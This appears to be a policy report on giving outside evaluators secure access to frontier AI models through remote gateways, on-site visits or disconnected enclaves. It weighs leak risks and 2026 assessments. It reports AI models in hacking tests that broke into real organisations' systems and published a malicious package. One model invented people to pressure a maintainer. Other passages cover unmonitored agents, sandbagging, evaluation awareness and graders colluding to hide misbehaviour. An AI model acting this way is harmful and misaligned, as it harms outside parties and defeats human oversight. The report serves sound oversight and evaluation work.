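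Black-box access is still enough for many claims. An evaluator can show that a model can do something dangerous by getting it to do so once. The evaluator can also determine from outputs whether a product refuses a fixed list of requests or how often it gives wrong answers, if the tests resemble real use. Deeper access matters most when the developer claims that something is absent.

### "The model cannot help a novice make a weapon"

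This claim is about ability, so evaluators need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. They should see the chain of thought and be able to fine-tune the model on a few correct answers, in case it is sandbagging. Fine-tuning also imitates what a thief could do with stolen weights. This level of access is roughly AL2, and access to activations would add little.

They also need to know which relevant topics the developer removed from the training data, what tools the model will have, and how it did in internal tests. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking that such tests measure the steps that would hold back someone making a biological weapon, not just general knowledge of microbiology. Twenty working days is a reasonable minimum for automated tests and expert red-teaming.

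A disconnected site can supply all of this, as long as the developer signs the fine-tuning program in advance. It is a poor place for a trial with real novices, since every participant would need an escort. Experts could review the model's instructions instead, but they may misjudge where a beginner would get stuck. If the developer admits that the model has the knowledge but relies on safeguards to block it, the safety claim is now about the safeguards. Evaluators should then try to jailbreak the finished product, which requires only black-box access and an exemption from the screening rules.

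### "The model does not behave differently when it thinks it is watched"

To check this, evaluators have to compare the model's behaviour when it recognises a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. For a useful answer, they need at least the ability to read and edit the chain of thought. If the written reasoning shows few signs of evaluation awareness, they also need to read and steer activations, because the model may be recognising tests without writing that down. That requires AL3 and more than 20 working days.

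Evaluators should ask for records of real use so they can build tests that resemble that use. They also need to know whether training rewarded the model for reasoning that looked good, since this could teach it to hide what it would otherwise write. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists repeated exposure of the chain of thought to such grading among the topics in Anthropic's August 2026 report.

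An isolated site has an advantage if staff use the model on the same network, because evaluators can run tests with the same tools, files and colleagues' names that appear in the model's daily work. A separate set of test machines might look different enough for the model to detect the test. Steering the model would have to happen inside the weight enclave, with signed tools, but the results are small enough to export.

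Even then, evaluators could report only that they found no difference with the methods they tried. Developers face the same limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### "The developer's safeguards cover all internal use"

This claim is about the company, so even full access to a model's weights can't settle it. Auditors need a list of every model in use, including old checkpoints and experimental versions, that shows each model's permissions and how it is monitored. They should compare the list with computing records and interview staff, either of which could reveal a missing model. They also need enough model access to stage a forbidden action and see whether an alarm goes off.

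METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that outsiders can assess some risks from AI agents used inside companies. It covered agents used at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

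Reviewers can also work from documents alone, though this gives less assurance. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". According to Mowshowitz, the same risk report disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. One such case is enough to disprove a claim about "all" internal use.

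A disconnected site can give auditors the records and staff they need, and they can read documents there without an outside link. The air gap may even help by limiting the number of places where a model could be running. It doesn't cover copies on connected servers, so auditors also have to examine the rest of the company. A few months of auditing at AAL-2 could support a claim about the systems sampled, but a claim about all systems would require the continuous monitoring and free choice of what to examine that come with AAL-3.

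## Choosing between remote, on-site and enclave access

A developer can give an outside evaluator access to a model in three ways. It can offer a remote connection through a guarded gateway, a server that checks who is logging in, limits what they can request and records what they do. It can invite the evaluator to work on site. Or it can load a copy of the model into an evaluation enclave, a separate and disconnected set of machines, and run approved outside tests there.

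A remote connection breaks a strict air gap, but on-site work and evaluation enclaves are both compatible with one. The choice between those two depends mostly on what the evaluator wants to check.

### How outside access can harm a developer

Giving evaluators access creates six main openings for an attacker:

- With stolen credentials, an attacker logs in using an evaluator's password or access key.
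- With a compromised evaluator network, an attacker breaks into the evaluator's own computers and uses the connections that the developer trusts.
- In distillation, someone copies a model through its answers, collecting enough of them to train an imitation.
- Hostile code or data can come in with a test, hidden in files that will run close to the model.
- A dishonest or careless evaluator can steal material, or leave it where others will find it.
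- Someone can use the results to smuggle data out, by hiding secrets in the files that the evaluator takes home.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (GPAI is general-purpose AI), Tlaie and Farrell (2025) rated threats to remote testing on two five-point scales, one for the attacker's resources and one for how far the threat depends on someone wanting to do harm. An access key accidentally posted in public scores lowest on both scales, while a state breaking into the evaluator's systems to steal weights scores highest. An expiry date on the key would limit the damage from the accident but would hardly slow down the state.

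Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and that guarding against these risks takes up the developer's staff time.

### Leaks through outside partners

The two best-known leaks of model weights both happened after a developer sent the files to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its language model LLaMA. On 3 March, a week after the first requests for access, someone posted the model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) later wrote to Meta to ask how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them.

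In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model from the French company Mistral on Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reported that Mistral's chief executive blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked file was a compressed copy of an old model, and its watermark didn't stop the employee from sharing it.

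Both cases show that a developer who hands over weights depends on every person who receives them and can't take them back. They are much weaker evidence about evaluators, because Mistral's customer was building products and Meta had opened LLaMA to researchers in general. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish used the two leaks to argue that auditors should work in secure rooms, but conceded in a footnote that neither leak came from an audit. They treated the cases as comparable because an auditor with a copy of the weights could leak them in the same way. That is true, but few evaluators get a copy, since most have only black-box access.

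A case from April 2026 is closer to how evaluators work. Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to about 40 companies because of the model's hacking ability, but members of a private chat group got access the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that one member was an Anthropic contractor and that the group worked out the model's online location from details in an earlier leak. The group had access for about two weeks, according to *Claude Mythos Accessed By Discord Group For 2 Weeks Before Anthropic Noticed*. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment and had found no evidence that the group reached Anthropic's own systems.

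The contractor wasn't reported to be an evaluator, but an evaluator's login could be misused in the same way. The damage was smaller than in the earlier leaks. The group could use the model but had no copy of the weights, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access. Meta couldn't do that once LLaMA's weights had leaked.

### The Irregular incident

The company Irregular tests the hacking ability of unreleased models for several developers. In 2026, Claude models running in its test environment reached real organisations' systems, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had done so too.

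According to OpenAI (2026), the model was taking a capture-the-flag test, in which it had to break into a simulated company and find a hidden piece of information. As in Anthropic's cases, its instructions wrongly said that it had no internet access. The fictional company's name happened to match a real web address. The model found the real website, mistook it for the target, broke in through a basic security flaw, and then found and used login details for the site. It didn't have to escape from a sandbox, because it already had internet access.

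Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why nobody noticed the problem. The engineers usually check that a made-up name doesn't belong to a real company, but this address was obscure and they missed it. The problem occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Automated monitors helped little because they look for signs of an attack, and the logs of a hacking test are full of such signs. Developers also typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to read logs by hand.

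These incidents harmed outsiders. Anthropic found that, in four runs against the company with the matching name, Claude Opus 4.7 had taken login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In a different test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model was also involved.

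The incident shows that an honest evaluator can be careless, and that a developer needs to inspect an evaluator's test environment before putting a powerful model in it. It doesn't show that evaluators steal models, since Irregular found no evidence that anyone had breached its customers' systems or leaked their data, and Anthropic ran these tests on machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems. It also doesn't show that developers would have been more careful, since Anthropic accepted that both sides could have checked the internet connections beforehand, and OpenAI's models broke out of the company's own test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face.

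The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in late July, but it had deliberately given the models internet access so that they would work under the same conditions as a human attacker, who can download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, the models took 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour.

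None of this could have happened on a disconnected network. Isolation is usually meant to protect the model from thieves, but in hacking tests it also protects the rest of the world from the model. The drawback is that it makes the tests less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers rely on the internet. Semafor nonetheless reported in August that the company had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test. Because evaluators are already giving up some realism, an air gap is less of a drawback than it would have been a year earlier.

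### RUSI's framework for secure access

The fullest published attempt to match risks to kinds of access is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The paper draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government and security firms. Google supported the project.

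They list seven risks. Four resemble the openings described above: model theft (including distillation), credential compromise, accidental exposure and model manipulation, in which an attacker alters the model. The other three are jailbreaks, capability reconstruction (learning enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model) and access persistence (a login that still works after the evaluation has ended). A developer can easily prevent access persistence by making every login expire.

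Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk:

| Kind of access | Rated high for | Rated medium for model theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Jailbreaks | Yes, through distillation |
| Reading the model's internals | Model theft, accidental exposure | No, rated high |
| Changing the model's internals | Manipulation, jailbreaks, harmful use, access persistence | Yes |

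Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access, while asking it questions is among the least dangerous. Their ratings come from expert judgement, and they call them indicative. They also say some of the threats are hypothetical and companies disclose few incidents. Most of their examples don't involve evaluators. For distillation, they cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have copied its models through mass automated queries. They class the LLaMA leak as accidental, although somebody must have chosen to upload the files.

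A high rating isn't necessarily a reason to refuse access. Finding jailbreaks is part of an evaluator's job, so the high rating for questions and answers is mainly a reason to protect the results. The ratings also don't reflect where the evaluator works. Someone who reads a model's activations in a guarded room with no outside connection has far fewer ways to steal the weights than someone who reads them over the internet. Hurel and colleagues cover this separately in a list of controls, including hardware enclaves, environments that block exports, security screening and logs of each session.

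The framework from Hurel and colleagues uses the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, AL1 to AL3, but defines them differently. It moves the raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2, where it also places the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. An agreement for "AL1 access" could therefore leave an evaluator unable to see the model's reasoning, which is another reason to list the permitted operations one by one.

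A larger gap in the framework is that Hurel and colleagues concentrate on harm people cause, deliberately or by accident, and only mention that a model may misbehave on its own. They published in May 2026, about two months before the incidents at Irregular and AISI came to light. An updated framework would need to rate the danger the model itself poses through each kind of access.

The first recommendation in RUSI's summary of the paper is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". In practice, that means adding a control for each risk instead of refusing access. This is reasonable for an ordinary company, where controls such as expiring logins and staff screening already exist. It is harder on an SL5 site because some of the necessary controls, such as a reliable detector for hostile test files, don't exist yet. Until they do, the developer has to accept some risk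 or limit what evaluators may bring in.

### Deeper access from a distance

Tlaie and Farrell wanted evaluators to see inside models and asked how to make that safe. They preferred on-site evaluation because the developer keeps full control of the weights and training data. But they called it "currently unfeasible" because no international body oversees AI the way the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear material, and governments might treat foreign inspectors as spies.

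That objection applies to compulsory inspections across borders. Tlaie and Farrell accepted that voluntary visits were already possible, and since then a few developers have let evaluators work inside their companies. An air-gapped developer could do the same without waiting for a treaty.

For remote work, Tlaie and Farrell surveyed ways to let an evaluator compute on a model without seeing it. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, was far from ready for large language models. They thought hardware enclaves were more promising. These are processor features that keep data encrypted in memory and shield it from the machine's operator, but in 2025 Tlaie and Farrell didn't know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights.

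Enclaves can run language models with little loss of speed if the software is configured well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on one machine with the enclave's protection on and off. With protection on, a language model ran about 1–3% slower when they configured the software well, and 30–40% slower with standard settings. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

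Speed is therefore no longer a good reason to reject hardware enclaves. Their vulnerability to physical attack is a better reason. The same survey notes that chip makers have accepted weaker protection against such attacks in return for low overhead. A developer couldn't safely send a protected machine to an evaluator's office, where a state's agents might open it. Hardware enclaves also don't restore an air gap, because if an evaluator reaches one over the internet, the machine holding the model has an outside connection.

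### The three routes compared

No one has published a trial that compares all three routes, so the table below combines the evidence from ordinary companies with what the SL5 draft would require.

| | Remote gateway | Work on site | Evaluation enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that remain | Stolen credentials, a compromised evaluator network, distillation, hidden data in results | Hostile test files, a dishonest or careless evaluator, hidden data in results | The same as on site, plus theft of the extra copy of the weights |
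| Tests possible | Questions and answers, agent tests, and any fine-tuning or internal analysis the gateway supports | All of these except live internet tests, plus records, interviews and tests of the model in its normal setting | Long automated runs, agent tests, fine-tuning and internal analysis on one checkpoint, without the internet |
| Cost | Lowest | Travel, vetting or escorts, and a secure room | Separate AI chips, a second secure site and staff to run it |
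| Delay | Days | Weeks with escorts, months if the evaluator needs full vetting | Months to build, then perhaps days or weeks for each model |
| Compatible with a strict air gap | No | Yes | Yes, if the enclave has no outside connection and staff carry the model and results by hand |

The drawbacks are the least certain part of this choice. Volkov and colleagues, who favour secure rooms, say they don't know whether working in one would cut an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten.

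A developer can make a gateway much safer without making it an air gap. Volkov and colleagues suggest giving evaluators locked-down laptops that have no USB port or printer and do little more than display a screen. Someone could still photograph or copy what they read, but taking large files would be slow. An attacker who broke into the gateway itself would not face that limit.

If developers compromise by copying a checkpoint from the isolated network to a connected server for evaluators to test, the weights become only as safe as that server. A thief needs only one copy, so keeping the training site air-gapped no longer protects the weights.

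An evaluation enclave avoids this by keeping the copy offline, but it gives the developer a second place to defend. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft doesn't mention evaluation enclaves, but under a strict reading of its rules, one would count as a weight enclave, where unsigned code is banned. The developer might reasonably relax that ban, because a hostile test could damage or search one checkpoint but would have no path to the training systems, and staff could wipe the machines afterwards. Outgoing files would then need a stricter check, because the test code would have run beside the weights.

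The evaluator also has to know that the copy in the enclave is the real model. Tlaie and Farrell recommend comparing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. Matching hashes show that two copies are identical, but confirming that the company uses that model in its daily work also requires access to records on site.

### A rule for choosing

The evaluator should first decide what observation would disprove the developer's claim, and then ask whether a copy of the model already runs on connected servers. If it does, remote access is usually the right choice for anything the gateway can support, because the developer has already accepted the risk of keeping those weights online and an evaluator's login adds comparatively little. A version with its refusals removed is an exception because it would be more useful to a criminal than the public product. Access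 to it needs tighter limits, such as short-lived logins and a small number of named users.

If every copy of the model has to stay behind the air gap, the evaluator should use an evaluation enclave to test claims about what the model can do and work on site to check claims about how the company uses it. The claim that a model can't help a novice make a weapon should be tested in an enclave, because the testing takes thousands of automated runs and some fine-tuning. The claim that safeguards cover all internal use has to be checked on site, where the records and staff are. The claim that a model behaves the same when its inputs suggest it is being watched also has to be checked at least partly on site, because the best tests use the files and tools of its normal work.

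A developer without an enclave can still admit evaluators to the site to check both kinds of claim, though long test runs will tie up escorts. An enclave can't replace a site visit, because it contains only the model. If a developer offers neither and proposes remote tests of a weaker public model instead, the evaluator should report that the isolated model is untested.

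## Bringing evaluators on site

An evaluator inside the company can watch its safeguards operate on real work, which an evaluator testing a copy of the model in an evaluation enclave can't do. The fullest published case for on-site evaluation is the paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues, which the AI governance research organisation GovAI released in September 2026. They argue that working on site gives evaluators deeper access and the developer better security.

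Bringing evaluators on site makes sense for sensitive material. An evaluator who works on a company computer in a company room needs no remote login, which could leak and stay valid for months. The developer can therefore show source code, monitoring systems and unreleased models without sending any of them outside.

Evaluators also see more on site. Developers keep changing their models' tools and permissions, so a replica built for remote testers soon goes out of date. Remote testers also can't easily tell whether the replica ever matched the real system. Inside the company, evaluators can examine the real system, question the engineer who built it, and compare the engineer's answers with what they see.

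Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is a good reason to start testing sooner, though it doesn't show that someone on site would have noticed the problem in time.

### The assessments of 2026

Evaluators have described four on-site assessments in enough detail to compare. Charnock and colleagues describe METR's and Redwood Research's visits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the other two. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI on the terms.

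| Assessment | Staff | Length | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One | Three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor internal AI agents, with permission to attack them | Covered only part of the monitoring |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | A small team | Six days | Records of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident | No chance to question the model involved and no direct access to infrastructure data; about a tenth of the agents' activity missing from the records |
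| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six | Four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some staff | Conversations with staff restricted; the two sides disagree about the scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Number not announced | Six weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with the raw chain of thought; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI decides whether to grant anything more |

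METR's visit to Anthropic was the first of its kind, and it found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. METR called one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the best evidence so far that on-site work finds weaknesses remote testers would miss, but it comes from one person's review of part of one company's monitoring. METR didn't describe testing whether the alarms reached someone who acted on them.

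The investigators who visited OpenAI planned to stay two days but stayed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. Reading one entry a second would take a person more than eight working weeks, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which cost roughly $400,000 to run and were often unreliable. The investigators also asked OpenAI how it had compiled the data and requested a fuller set of transcripts. Charnock and colleagues think such exchanges are easier in person, especially about sensitive material, though they accept that remote evaluators can ask the same questions.

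The November pilots followed public promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and on 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to study a large training run, and Goodfire is to analyse models' internals.

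Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI is by far the largest with published staffing, at about 100 person-weeks (six people for four months), compared with three for METR's visit to Anthropic. The team is looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the safeguards on itself or its successors. OpenAI and Apollo Research set out four claims to check: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI promised records of changes made during training, a list of behaviours its monitors had flagged, researchers to explain them, and computing power for Apollo Research's own tests.

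Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a narrower task. It will review the tests OpenAI already uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring instead of doing the task), and judge how well those tests capture the behaviour. It can also run some tests of its own. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It plans to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment.

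### Rules from banking, nuclear safeguards, secret facilities and the courts

AI developers can base their procedure for receiving outside evaluators on older kinds of inspection. Charnock and colleagues collect the rules that several of these use, and the rules already include most of the steps an AI developer would need.

When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank has to provide secured offices and individual workstations in a room that locks. Inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems. The scope, timetable and resources are fixed beforehand, and people who join the team from outside sign individual confidentiality agreements. Unlike a bank facing its supervisor, an AI developer can turn evaluators away. The methods also differ, since an inspector can learn a great deal from reading a loan file, but METR had to attack Anthropic's monitors to find out how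 well they worked.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency may visit only agreed "strategic points" within the nuclear sites that a state has declared. The state can have its own people accompany them and must approve each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. Limiting inspectors to fixed points works because nuclear material is physical, and they can measure what passes each point. It would work less well for AI models, because model weights are files and a developer could run a second copy somewhere outside the agreed points. Fixed points would also prevent evaluators from following up unexpected findings, which is much of the reason for being on site.

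Visitors to US facilities for the most sensitive intelligence hand over their phones and other electronic devices, and anyone without a clearance stays with a cleared escort throughout. The SL5 draft's rules for Red Zones follow the same practice. Evaluators differ from visitors to intelligence facilities, and from those covered by the Department of Energy's escort rule, because evaluators have to see some of what the rules hide and then tell the public what it means.

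Patent lawsuits offer the closest match on trade secrets, because the visitor may be working for a direct competitor. Under rules from the federal court for the Northern District of California, the other side's reviewers read source code on the owner's secured computers at its lawyers' offices. They can't take copies away, and someone logs every inspection. But a reviewer can learn how a program works by reading its code, while an evaluator usually has to run a model to learn what it does. An air-gapped developer also couldn't send the weights to a law firm without giving up the air gap. And if the owner of the code hides a file, the other side can go to the judge, an option the 2026 evaluators didn't have.

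### The procedure from vetting to departure

*Vetting.* OpenAI reviews and approves every member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. This helps keep out spies and people with a stake in a rival. It also gives the developer a say in who examines it, and the people it least wants may be those most likely to find fault. Whenever the developer rejects someone, evaluators should at least ask for a reason and record it.

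The contract sets the terms for confidentiality, legal protections and disputes, and it protects both sides. The evaluator's lawyers have to spend time on it before any work starts. Transluce takes its disagreements first to a contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly, so a manager who dislikes a request can't stall it by ignoring it.

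*Scope.* A written scope keeps evaluators away from secrets unrelated to the assessment, but it may also keep them from seeing the problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends starting from the developer's safety claims, but the scope of Apollo's own pilot was still disputed. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). The claim that "training did not incentivise subversion" doesn't specify which models or stages of training it covers, and a scope that named them would leave less room for dispute.

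*Developer-owned devices.* OpenAI supplies the computers for Transluce's work on site. Using company laptops makes it harder to carry files away and lets the security team see what evaluators do. But evaluators then have to work without their familiar software and draft criticism of the company on a machine it controls. Charnock and colleagues mention having a third party hold notes in escrow as one way to restrict what leaves the building. Escrow could also keep an evaluator's early suspicions from the developer.

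Giving evaluators a separate, supervised room reduces what they overhear or see on other people's screens, but it also cuts them off from the casual conversations that make a site visit worthwhile. A room near the team being assessed and far from everyone else would be a sensible compromise.

*Logged, read-only access.* Read-only access stops an evaluator from breaking something by accident or altering it on purpose. Logging lets the developer see if someone goes outside the scope, and it gives the evaluator proof of what they examined. Testing a safeguard also requires permission to set it off. A live test can flood the security team with false alarms, so Charnock and colleagues suggest tagging the evaluator's traffic so that staff can filter out those alarms. The monitor being tested must not be able to see the tag, or the evaluator will learn only how it treats tagged traffic.

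Interviews are useful because staff know things that nobody has written down, and sometimes have worries that they haven't taken to management. OpenAI has pre-approved certain employees to speak with Apollo Research. Any other employee who approaches the evaluators has to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the point or the evaluators can establish it independently. These rules limit leaks and keep one person's mistaken remark out of a public report. But an employee who distrusts management can speak to the evaluators only with management's knowledge, and so may well stay silent.

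Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

*Requests for more access.* An evaluator can't list in advance every record it will need. Transluce can ask for more during its work, OpenAI decides whether to agree, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what it got. The developer avoids an open-ended commitment, but the evaluator may lose days waiting, or lose the lead it was following. Charnock and colleagues argue that the developer should agree unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluator that reason. Their approach is better for a short visit, because a slow answer can come too late to be useful.

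At the end of the visit, the evaluator returns the laptop, the developer closes every login, and someone screens the notes and results before these leave the site. An evaluator who later doubts a figure can't check it from outside, so the agreement should require the developer to keep the underlying records until the report is published and allow a return visit to consult them.

*Cooling-off.* OpenAI's protocol for the November pilots provides for cooling-off periods. The usual precedents come from financial supervision. Certain senior US bank examiners may not accept pay from a bank they examined for one year, and senior auditors must wait a year before taking a senior financial job at a client. These rules discourage examiners and auditors from going easy on a future employer. For AI, Charnock and colleagues instead propose a wait before an evaluator can join one of the developer's competitors,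 to protect trade secrets. An agreement may need both restrictions. Together they would bar a young researcher from many of the best jobs in the field for a year, which would make it harder for organisations that depend on such people to hire them.

### Trade secrets, legal exposure and staff time

Developers worry that evaluators will learn secrets, and the most awkward ones are in people's heads. Someone who spends months beside a research team learns how its engineers approach a problem, and screening at the door can't remove that knowledge. Charnock and colleagues reply that vetting, supervision and cooling-off periods reduce the danger, whereas an employee may be free to leave for a competitor the next day. A well-restricted evaluator could in some respects be the smaller risk. That is a fair point about any one person, but an organisation that works inside several rival companies would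 also need a separate team for each, if it has enough people.

Embedded evaluators may also find something that exposes the developer to a lawsuit, such as a monitoring system that missed unauthorised activity after the developer had publicly vouched for it. A confidentiality agreement won't necessarily keep the finding private. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them, which puts more open companies at a disadvantage.

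Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree to tell the developer about any legal demand for their records, unless the law forbids it, and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive parts. The developer could also check a draft for factual errors and publish a response. Otherwise, they say, developers will largely have to accept the risk, because a review that could never find anything embarrassing would give little assurance. They also raise the possibility of exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication. These might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were worst.

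The last objection is that hosting evaluators takes staff time, because security staff must vet the visitors, engineers must answer their questions, and lawyers must draft the agreement. Charnock and colleagues answer that much of this work resembles taking on a new employee, and that standard contracts and a single liaison would reduce it. The developer can also reuse some of the evidence, for example in the reports on internal use that California's SB 53 requires.

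Charnock and colleagues expect the strain to be worse for the evaluators, and they are probably right. They want assessments to run continuously, because a company may change its monitoring soon after the evaluators leave. METR needed three weeks of one person's time to examine part of one company's monitoring. Covering several developers permanently would take many more qualified people, some of whom would have to give up pre-release testing. Where continuous work isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues recommend periodic visits of flexible length, with extra visits after a serious incident.

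### What an air gap would change

Nobody has reported that any of the 2026 assessments took place on an air-gapped network. In OpenAI's training environment, the models are offline, but the machines around them have some outside connections. Much of the procedure would still work at an isolated site, since company laptops and locked rooms don't depend on an internet connection. The main differences would be who can come at short notice, what they can bring, and whom they can consult.

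An urgent incident investigation would need people who were already vetted, or escorts who were free to accompany them. Escorts would be a poor solution for a long assessment. If all six of Apollo Research's evaluators worked in one room and kept the same hours, two of the developer's most trusted employees would have to sit with them full time for four months. Full vetting also takes months, but a developer has to do most of it only once. An air gap therefore strengthens the case for a standing team that is always cleared to enter, rather than occasional short visits.

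The $400,000 of AI analysis would be harder to replace. Charnock and colleagues describe the cost as API credits, so the investigators were using models hosted on someone's servers. On an isolated network they would have to use a model already there, most likely one of the developer's own and possibly a close relative of the model under investigation. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model used as a grader could cooperate with the model it is grading to hide misbehaviour, and an investigator would have the same worry about an AI assistant. An evaluator could ask to bring in another company's model with downloadable weights, but the developer would then have to screen a very large file in which hostile instructions are difficult to detect, and find spare chips to run the model.

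Evaluators at an isolated site cannot call outside experts, because phones are banned from the room, so the team needs to include everyone whose expertise it expects to use. Sending two people is also safer than sending one, because the second can confirm what the first saw if the developer later disputes it.

Evaluators might find it harder to follow staff discussions at an air-gapped facility. The company would probably keep ordinary email and chat on a separate, connected network, and staff could start discussing a decision about a model on one network and finish on the other. Evaluators with access to only one would miss part of the discussion, so they should ask for access to both and for records of what was transferred between them.

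An air gap would make it easier for a developer to allow a test that Charnock and colleagues suggest, in which a capable model is told to try to escape from the sandboxes where the developer's agents actually work. They know of no outside evaluator who has tried it. After the summer of 2026, a developer with connected machines has good reason to refuse. An isolated network lowers the risk, but an escaped model could still damage the developer's own systems, so the test would need a confined part of the network and a way to stop it quickly.

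## Running tests in an evaluation enclave

For many tests, the developer only needs to provide a copy of the model. It can run these tests in an evaluation enclave, the separate, disconnected set of machines described earlier. The evaluator hands over a test, the machines run it on the model, and the evaluator receives only the results that both sides have agreed to release.

Running tests in an evaluation enclave protects the model, because the evaluator never holds the weights. It protects the evaluator less, because if the developer owns the machines, its staff can normally read everything on them, including the test questions. Hardware enclaves are a different kind of protection. They are processor features that keep data encrypted in memory, and they can hide the test questions as well.

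### Disconnected machines and hardware enclaves

The word "enclave" causes much of the confusion. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the word can mean a physically separate component with its own processor and memory. A hardware enclave, by contrast, shares its processor and memory with the rest of the machine and relies mainly on encryption to keep other software out.

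Disconnecting a machine stops attackers who work over a network, but not someone sitting at the keyboard. A hardware enclave does roughly the reverse. It guards against someone with access to the machine, but the machine may be online the whole time, and an enclave rented from a cloud company normally is. An Anthropic paper on running models this way lists three properties of an enclave: even the operating system can't read its memory, debugging tools don't work inside it, and the chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which code is running.

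A developer can have both protections by switching on the hardware enclave in a machine that has no outside connection. Google Cloud already sells something similar, offering its Gemini models on NVIDIA machines in the customer's own building, with an air-gapped option. According to IT-Online, the encryption is meant to keep the customer's prompts private and protect Gemini's code from unauthorised access. Google offers this to customers rather than evaluators, and a model on sale is less sensitive than one a company keeps for itself. Still, a developer that puts encrypted copies of a model in customers' buildings can't easily argue that it could never provide one to evaluators.

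An SL5 site must be air-gapped, but a hardware enclave is optional. It is worth the added effort when evaluators want to keep their test questions from the developer or want proof of what was run.

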